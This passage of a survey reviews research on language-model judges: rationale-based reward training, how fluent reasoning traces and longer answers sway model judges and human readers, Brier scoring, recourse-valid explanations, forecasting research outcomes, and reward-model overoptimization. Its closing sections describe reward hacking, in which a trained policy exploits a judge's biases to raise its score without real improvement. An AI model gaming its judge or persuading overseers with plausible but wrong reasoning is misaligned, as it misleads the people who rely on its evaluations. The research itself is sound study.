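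Human explanations are expensive, so most training data has none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used explanations for 12,000 pairs to help train a judge on another 48,000 pairs that had only preferences. One helper model learned from the explanations to write a list of key points that a good critique should cover. A second helper marked each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If m, u and e are the numbers of each, the critique's score is

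2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If the judge's reasons cover two key points, miss one and misstate one, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The score adds to the judge's reward only when the verdict is correct. If all the judge's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, the judge revises one of them using the key points and the marks.

With Qwen3-4B, judges trained this way averaged 69.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for verdict-only training. With Gemma-3-12B, the averages were 70.3% and 67.4%. Without the reward for critiques, the Gemma judge's average fell to 68.2%, and the share of its correct verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 17% to 26%. The Qwen judges wrote critiques of similar length under the different training methods, so the better reasons did not come simply from writing more.

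Li and colleagues also trained judges with the reward from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. The Qwen judge scored 65.9% and the Gemma judge 66.6%, no better than with verdict-only training. But that reward needs human explanations for every pair, so these judges trained on only a fifth of the data.

Another test by Li and colleagues weakens the case that the human explanations produced the whole gain. The helper that writes the key points normally keeps training alongside the judge, and on most pairs it learns only from which verdicts were correct. When they stopped training the helper after it had learned from the human explanations, the Gemma judge averaged 66.7%, slightly below verdict-only training.

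## Judges and readers misled by fluent reasoning

Many models return a reasoning trace with their answer, and developers often show the judge both. The trace might reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the answer alone. For example, anyone checking the wrong solution to Tim's cable bill can see that it priced the bundle at $8. But a long, orderly trace might also make a wrong answer look carefully checked.

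### Answers with and without their reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested ten judges on answers to factual and mathematical questions. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. The judges marked each answer once without its reasoning trace and once with it. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without giving any reasoning of their own.

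The table shows results on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of them correctly. Each cell gives the percentage without the trace, then with it.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 96 | 50 → 86 | 58.2 → 33.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94 → 94 | 58 → 74 | 54.0 → 41.4 |
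| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75 → 85 | 19 → 57 | 79.4 → 52.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89 → 83 | 30 → 29 | 74.0 → 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 | 63.4 → 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 | 75.8 → 84.0 |

Tu and colleagues class the last three judges as strong, based on their size and their accuracy in answering questions. The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers after reading the traces. In one case, Qwen3-8B placed the Green Day song "21 Guns" on the wrong album and then invented a name for the girl in its video. Everything after the first mistake was consistent with it, which may be why weak judges found such traces convincing.

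Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 became more accurate, but they also rejected more correct answers. Claude rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8%. Of the ten judges, only Claude with the traces and GLM-4-Z1 without them exceeded that score.

The strong judges lost their advantage when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning traces and 87% with them, and its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Claude's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 12% to 63%, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

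Some of these errors may be arguable. When asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but the official answer was 1957. The model wrote in its trace that Toyota sold its first car there in 1958 but that some sources give 1957 for the first import. A judge that accepts 1958 after reading this counts as misled, even though the question is ambiguous.

### Why accepting more answers can help or hurt

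With Qwen3-8B as the judge, a trace improved verdicts on right answers but lowered overall accuracy. The table counts the model's correct verdicts on the same 500 answers.

| Answers | Correct verdicts without the trace | Correct verdicts with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 116 right | 98 | 111 |
| 384 wrong | 193 | 55 |
| All 500 | 291 (58.2%) | 166 (33.2%) |

The judge gained 13 correct verdicts on the right answers and lost 138 on the wrong ones. In general, if a share p of the answers is right, and the trace raises acceptance of right answers by r and of wrong answers by w, accuracy changes by

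p·r − (1 − p)·w

Here r is 11.2 percentage points and w is 35.9. If both stayed the same, the trace would raise accuracy only on a set where more than about 76% of the answers were right.

Qwen3-8B solved 94% of a set of school arithmetic problems. When it judged those solutions, the reasoning traces raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong solutions, up from 12. A judge that accepted every solution would have scored 94.0%, so the gain is weak evidence of its ability to find errors. On 140 competition problems, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, the traces lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

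### Irrelevant facts in the reasoning

To find out what the judges respond to, Tu and colleagues inserted four irrelevant facts into Qwen3-8B's traces, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They call this disrupting fluency, though each inserted sentence reads well and the insertions instead make the trace as a whole less coherent. They then made some of the facts false, changing 365 days to 100. The table gives the percentage of answers that four judges accepted when the insertions came at the start of the trace. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

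| Judge | No trace | Original trace | With true facts | With one false fact | With mostly false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63 | 91 | 61 | 59 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 97 | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 49 | 18 | 13 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The irrelevant facts alone caused most of the decline, and making them false had a smaller and less consistent effect. Their position also mattered, as GPT-4o still accepted 39% of the answers when the true facts came at the end.

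None of these insertions changed whether an answer was right, so an ideal judge would have ignored them. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted so few answers that it must have rejected at least 97% of the right ones. The form of the reasoning therefore also influenced the strong judges, and in this test it made them too strict. The experiment doesn't show how well judges detect a false statement that the answer depends on, because all the false statements were irrelevant to the answer.

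### Why longer answers win

A similar problem affects judges that choose between two answers, because they tend to prefer the longer one. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly through the information it adds. They divide the quality Q of an answer z to a question x into two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

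D is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured as an entropy. H increases with length.

One study used GPT-4 to both write and judge answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The same answer pasted three times was longer but added no information, and it won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers written to be illogical or biased also lost to the originals, although they held about as much information. When GPT-4 was told to write in more detail, its answers beat its ordinary ones 65.8% of the time, while its concise answers beat them 16.0% of the time.

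These results show that repetition alone doesn't make the judge prefer an answer, and that both information and desirability affect its choice. They don't show that the two add up as in the formula, which combines a probability with an entropy but doesn't specify their weights. A preference for more information also isn't always a bias, since a fuller answer may be more useful. People who compared the same answers chose the detailed ones 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%, so GPT-4's preference for detail was close to theirs.

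### Controlling for length

To remove the effect of length, researchers can compare answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues wrote five reference answers to every AlpacaEval instruction, one in each length band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each new answer with the reference in its band. A 210-word answer can still be compared with a 390-word one, and forcing an answer into a band may make it worse.

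Another method is regression, which AlpacaEval uses for its "length-controlled" win rate. In simplified form, the researcher fits

P(A wins) = σ(q + β·(length of A − length of B))

and then sets the difference in length to zero. Suppose q is 0.2, β is 0.4 per hundred words and A is 200 words longer. A wins with probability σ(1.0), or 73%, but the adjusted figure is σ(0.2), or 55%.

The table compares the two methods. It shows the percentage of times each of three styles of GPT-4 answer beat the reference. The prompt for the last style asked for detail, relevance and logic together.

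| Style | GPT-4 judging, original lengths | People, original lengths | GPT-4, regression | GPT-4, matched lengths | People, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues compare the regression figures with human choices at the original lengths, find gaps of up to 24 points, and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. This is an unfair test of regression, which estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. The regression figures differ from human choices at matched lengths by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Matching the lengths still did better, with gaps of about one point.

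Regression can also overcorrect for length. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation may be longer because it makes an additional argument, so adjusting for length removes part of that argument's effect. In the table, the third style fell from 70.2% to 49.4% after adjustment, below the plain detailed style, although people also preferred it when lengths were matched. The regression may have counted some of the style's real quality as an effect of length.

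For critiques and lists of reasons, researchers can instead fix the number of points, as in the earlier comparison with human reasons.

### What readers reward

Judges are often checked against human votes, so it matters what people reward in an explanation. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) scored answers to mathematics and logic questions on 12 qualities and trained a model to predict from the scores which answer people had preferred. Correctness, completeness and plausibility, which they define as whether an explanation "sounds right" regardless of truth, were among the best predictors. When GPT-4o assigned the scores, plausibility was the best predictor on both datasets, ahead of correctness. When three of the researchers assigned them by hand, the best predictor was completeness on one dataset and correctness on the other.

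The analysis can't show that explanations won votes because they sounded plausible, since correct explanations usually sound plausible too. But readers who can't check a calculation have little besides plausibility to judge it by.

Omissions are especially hard for readers to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of reasoning about a moral situation. Readers reported an error in 69% of the texts that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16% of the texts that had none. Readers noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident, but the tone didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. Model judges also had trouble noticing omissions, as they did with the incomplete medical notes discussed earlier.

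### Longer explanations and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on length. In its main test of length, 179 people read a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A".

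People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing. The same measure was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities, so these contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

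Most of these readers lacked the knowledge to check the answers, which probably made them easier to sway. Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their own decisions (5.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale) whether they read an explanation of an AI system's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or no explanation.

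People may catch errors best in medium-length answers, but the evidence is thin. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people checked 15 answers to reasoning questions. When an answer was wrong, their estimated chance of judging it correctly was 54% at medium length, 25% for short answers and 31% for long ones. Only seven answers were wrong, an average of two or three per length, so differences between the questions may account for the result.

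### People who read traces and critiques

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a human version of the experiment with and without traces. They showed 125 high-school graduates answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. The table gives percentages.

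| Readers saw the answer and | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade readers whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. Showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which suggests that readers learned something from it. Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against the answer, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points. With about 100 judgements in each cell, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

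Readers' ratings of how helpful the traces were give better evidence that they mistake a feeling of understanding for accuracy. When readers said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time.

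Similar problems arise when people use a model's critique to check another model's work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini with help from an AI assistant. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

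People who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate than unassisted people when the assistant was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right but lowered it significantly below the unassisted level when it was wrong. The verdict seems to have been an important cause of that drop, because reasoning without a verdict did no significant harm. After people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

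*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance when people saw a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant.

Reviewers who read the same critique may also give more similar scores. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

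### When reasoning provides real evidence

Judges can still benefit from seeing the reasoning. Reading the trace led Claude to correctly switch to rejecting 16.6% of the Natural Questions answers, and to wrongly switch to accepting only 0.6%. People can benefit too. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered questions about trust more accurately and confidently when they could read a model's explanations.

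Reasoning traces probably help a judge most when the judge knows more than the model that wrote them. Claude could find fault with Qwen3-8B's traces but not reliably with DeepSeek-V3.1's. However, when the two larger Qwen3 models answered the factual questions, the traces improved even a strong judge's accuracy in only three of 12 comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the judge in all three, and its accuracy rose by no more than 4 points.

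How well a judge performs also depends on the kind of error. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that judges help more on logical and mathematical problems than on questions of factual recall, presumably because a judge can check a step of logic from the text alone. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), models judged medical reasoning most reliably when errors broke a clear rule, such as that a cause must come before its effect. The judges' accuracy often exceeded 70%, even where the model that wrote the reasoning was right less than half the time. Some of these scores may be easy to reach, since a judge that rejects every answer from a model that is right 30% of the time is also 70% accurate.

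*When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found that judges favour solutions that resemble their own. This preference can't explain most of the effect of DeepSeek-V3.1's traces. With the traces, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 94% of its own wrong answers to the factual questions, but Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of them and GPT-4o accepted 87%.

A judge also needs to be able to check what it reads before giving a verdict. Tu and colleagues allowed their judges only a one-word answer, although reasoning before answering helps many judges with mathematics. They did not test whether GPT-4o or Claude would still have accepted most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers after working through the traces step by step.

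## Checking judgements against what happens afterwards

Fluent reasoning can mislead both a judge and the people whose votes serve as reference labels, but it can't change the result of an experiment or whether advice works when someone follows it.

A fair test of this kind needs a judgement recorded before the result came in. The result also can't appear in the model's training data or in anything the model can look up. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI met this condition in a test called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then gives the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

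Such results are scarce. The paired test in the earlier example needed about 700 items to detect a gain of four percentage points, and Bio-Probe has 21. Results also exist only for what people tried. If a laboratory carries out only the plans its judge recommends, nobody learns whether the rejected plans would have worked.

### Scoring a stated probability

Counting right and wrong verdicts ignores how sure the judge was. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes this into account. For N predictions it is

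Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the judge gave to an event and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a judge gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. If an event has a true probability q and the judge states p, the expected score is

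q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the judge, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Some natural alternatives lack this property. Under a rule that averages the absolute difference between p and o, a judge that estimates a 70% chance of an event would get its best expected score by reporting 100%.

Suppose a judge predicts which plan will do better in each of 100 pairs of research plans. It first gives only a probability for each pair, then repeats the task, writing a long critique before each probability.

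| Method | Correct predictions | Probability given to its choice | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 65 | 65% | 0.228 |
| Long critique first | 68 | 90% | 0.266 |

The second score is 0.68 × 0.1² + 0.32 × 0.9² = 0.266. The judge got three more pairs right after writing critiques, but its score is worse than if it had answered 50% every time. Nearly all of the score comes from the 32 wrong predictions at 90% confidence.

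The critiques in this invented example did add information. A developer who noticed that "90%" meant 68% in practice could replace 90% with 68%, which would improve the score to 0.218, better than without the critiques. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when it explained its verdicts on MT-Bench, although those verdicts were compared with human votes.

### Advice that is true and doesn't work

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tests explanations by whether acting on them could succeed. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Under the rules, either fact is enough to bar it. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, generated an explanation that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again,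 this time because of the home.

An explanation has what the study calls recourse validity if changing the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval. Let x be the refused request, D the rules, and C the facts cited in the explanation, leaving out whatever defines the request itself. (A student who wants a grant can't solve the problem by asking for something else.) The explanation is valid if

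D(y) = ALLOW for some request y that differs from x only in C

Here, a reason is a set of facts that would cause a refusal by itself, but wouldn't if any fact were removed. An explanation is therefore valid if and only if it cites at least one fact from every reason. The family's refusal has two reasons, the assets and the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets is invalid. If all the reasons share a fact, citing every fact in any one reason is enough, because that includes the shared fact.

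The study used seven simplified rule systems, four for access to computer systems and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each allows so few combinations of facts (576 to 5,376) that a program can check them all. In six of the seven systems, fixing only one reason would not have reversed the decision in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts. Under the standard prompt, 17,859 explanations gave at least one reason in full, but in 37% of these, a person who fixed only what the explanation named would still have been refused.

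The check is exact only once the facts cited in an explanation have been identified, and another model, Qwen3-14B, had to do that. On 200 explanations that the author also labelled by hand, the check gave the same result with either set of labels 95% of the time. The check is also lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even one it doesn't suggest. When three smaller models had to specify the exact change, following their valid explanations exactly worked only 59% to 64% of the time.

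### Asking the judge a different question

Three model judges each read 2,800 of these explanations and rated them from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether the reasons were true, whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall.

The study uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separate valid explanations from invalid ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two valid explanations get ratings of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones get 5 and 3. The valid explanation is rated higher in two of the four comparisons, tied in one and rated lower in one, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

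| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges' ratings of correctness were almost useless for finding advice that works. On refusals with several reasons, even an exact check of whether the explanation gave a true reason did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49, so careless reading was not the main problem. On refusals with a single reason, the same check reached 0.93 for the smaller models' explanations.

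GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 0.97, up from 0.62, on the same explanations when it was asked about the result. The study did not vary how much the judges wrote, so it doesn't directly compare the effect of length with the effect of the question. But changing only the question produced a much larger gain than most of those found in other experiments from adding a rationale. Having a judge write a longer critique of whether the reasons are true would improve its answer to a question that doesn't identify which advice works.

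The new question helped only if the judge could answer it. Qwen3.8-27B reached just 0.67 with it, lower than with its rating of overall quality. The judges' success may also come partly from a preference for fuller explanations, because counting the cited facts alone gave an AUROC of 0.87 among explanations of the same refusal.

The ratings for overall quality show that what a judge has already considered can affect its next verdict. In the combined prompt, the question about the result came just before the one about quality. When Luna answered each question in a separate call, on 700 of the same explanations, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUROC for the result stayed at about 0.97.

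Longer explanations sometimes gave better advice in the study. When the prompt told three small models to address the applicant and lifted a limit of two to four sentences, their share of valid explanations rose by 10 to 25 points. Telling them to address the applicant but keeping the limit changed the share by no more than 4 points. Lifting the limit probably helped because the models had room to mention more of the reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped more directly, with gains of 14 to 61 points for the 14 open models that had clear room to improve.

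Reasoning before the explanation also helped. Four open models produced valid explanations for 40% to 77% of refusals with reasoning off or at low effort, and for 89% to 99% with it on or at high effort, although they cited less than one additional fact on average. They still had trouble with refusals that had four or more reasons, producing valid explanations for 62% to 94% of them.

### Predicting which research idea works

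Applying the rules for a housing application gives an answer at once, but testing a research idea may take months, so a judge that could predict the result would be valuable. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models a research goal and two competing ideas, asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks, and checked the answers against the measured results. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a program that retrieved related papers. Since o3 reasons before it answers, reasoning was evidently not enough for this task. However, both models date from early 2025, and Wen and colleagues attribute the result partly to how people used them.

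Training on past results can help models predict which research ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compared ideas using records from Papers with Code, a website that listed the best published results on many benchmarks. After training on such comparisons, relatively cheap models matched or beat the strongest general models. The records may contain errors, and they cover only language processing. The experiments don't establish how much such a model would help researchers choose what to work on.

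Other later events are weaker labels because they partly measure opinion. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) had models predict which of two papers would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a project's value. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of later work much better than its specific methods. Resemblance to later papers is an imperfect measure of a proposal's quality, because a proposal that nobody pursued could still have been good.

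### Expert opinions of safety proposals

Some research, particularly on the risks of future AI systems, has no agreed measure of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The labels are expert opinions, so they don't show which projects would have succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to score each proposal alone and four more to discuss it. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the label. Scores from other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals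 with that person, agreed with the labels 77% of the time.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. With 92 pairs, a judge that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be a roughly two in five chance of at least one scoring about 60%.

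Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, and this is harder to attribute to chance. Its agreement with the labels rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored them separately. The first gain is about 11 of the 92 pairs. If each pair counts as one verdict, that gain is significant at the 5% level only if no more than about 33 verdicts changed. None of the other four models in this part of the study improved in both settings.

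The models' written reasons helped to identify one cause of their errors. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack, and judges were instructed not to focus on how well it did so. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' reasons suggested that 42% of their predictions rested on how well the proposals answered it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points. That is only about three of the 18 pairs, but it supports what the reasons suggested.

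Models given examples of earlier preferences often looked for the techniques a particular researcher tended to like. This could raise a model's score for predicting opinions without making it any better at predicting which projects would work.

Later events could probably settle some of the researchers' disagreements but not others. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality, or combined them differently, and no experimental result would show which weighting was right. A further 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal.

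Another benchmark, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), measures research judgement by results. It gives a model eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decides which experiments to run, a separate coding model carries them out, and the first model uses the results to plan the next ones. The first model's score depends on how much computation its experiments need to reach the same result as a human expert, and nobody grades its arguments.

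When Sherburn published the benchmark in October, the best model was Claude Opus 5.5, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed about 43% of the computation the best expert used. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it the following month, but warns that some of the answers may have leaked to the model. A model in TasteVal can recover from a bad guess once it sees the data, whereas a judge in TASTE has to choose between two written plans without feedback. A model's agreement with experts may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can conduct experiments.

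Neither TASTE nor *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tests whether a written critique helps a judge predict a result. TASTE varied the amount of reasoning but used opinions as labels. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, which studied refused requests, had an exact check but varied only the question. A direct test would have one judge give a probability for each item, first without a critique and then with one, and compare the two Brier scores. The refused requests would suit this test well, because a program can check thousands of explanations in the time it takes to run a single research project. GPT-6 Luna's ratings are already so nearly perfect that a critique could hardly improve them, but Qwen3.8-27B's have plenty of room for improvement.

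## Using reasoned judgements to train other models

Developers also use a judge's verdicts to train other models. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a question, the judge scores or compares them, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. After many rounds, the policy may write answers unlike any that researchers tested the judge on. Suppose a judge slightly overrates answers that end with an offer of further help. This bias might change one verdict in a hundred on a fixed test, but training rewards the policy slightly more whenever it adds such an offer, so it may soon add one to every answer.

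This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy gets higher scores from its judge without improving by the intended standard. A judge that writes a rationale might be harder to exploit, because it can check more of an answer before scoring it. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show whether it will stay accurate when a policy is trained on its scores.

### Rating the policy with a second judge

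To detect reward hacking, researchers need a measure of quality that plays no part in the training. Because a study needs a great many ratings, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This reference judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller judges learned from the labels. Each smaller judge then trained a policy, which the reference judge rated at intervals.

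The reference judge's rating typically rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller judge's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the rating followed the formula

rating = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constants α and β depend on the judge. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the rating peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and is back to zero when d is about 12. With β = 0.3, it peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10. In the experiments, α was about the same for judges of every size and only β changed, so a better judge allowed more training before the policy got worse.

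Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, has a reference judge with 70 billion parameters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that the directions of the two curves matter more than the gap between them. A judge that scores every answer one point too high raises its whole curve by a point, but can't make one curve rise while the other falls. The same paper warns that the reference judge is still "not ground truth". If a policy learns to write answers that both judges overrate, both curves will rise.

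### Accurate judges that train poor policies

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two judges whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The trained model's average score on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions improved with one judge, Qwen3-14B, and collapsed with the other, RRM-32B. Across all the judges in the study, accuracy correlated only weakly with the results of training (0.22 to 0.38), compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for a measure that also required sound reasons. However, the study included only a handful of judges, and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which left little variation in accuracy to compare with the training results.

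In a wider test of 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and how well it chose the best of 16 answers. The score predicted training results much less well. When the reward model and the policy came from the same starting model and used similar training questions, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Reward models built from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when their scores were among the highest. Choosing among 16 answers is less demanding because the model that writes them doesn't change in response to the reward model.

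Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on how a judge ranks answers, while training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose one judge gives three answers 2, 5 and 8, and another gives them 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance of the second judge's scores is 900 times smaller. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

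V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's own answers. A variance 900 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time nearly ten times as long. Developers usually rescale a judge's scores, so what matters in practice is how well the judge separates this policy's answers compared with other answers. The same judge may separate one policy's answers well and another's badly.

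Judges that write rationales may be especially prone to this problem, since writing an explanation often narrows the score distribution. A common reward is the probability the judge assigns to the policy's answer being better than a comparison answer, and after reasoning this probability is often close to 0 or 1. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% with a judge that reasoned, 35.1% with one that didn't and 33.2% with a scalar reward model. When the reward was instead the number of comparisons an answer won against other answers, win rates with the reasoning judge were 38.7% to 41.3%. Wang and colleagues don't report results with this second reward for a judge without reasoning, so the gain may not depend on the rationale.

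### Higher ratings with reasoning judges

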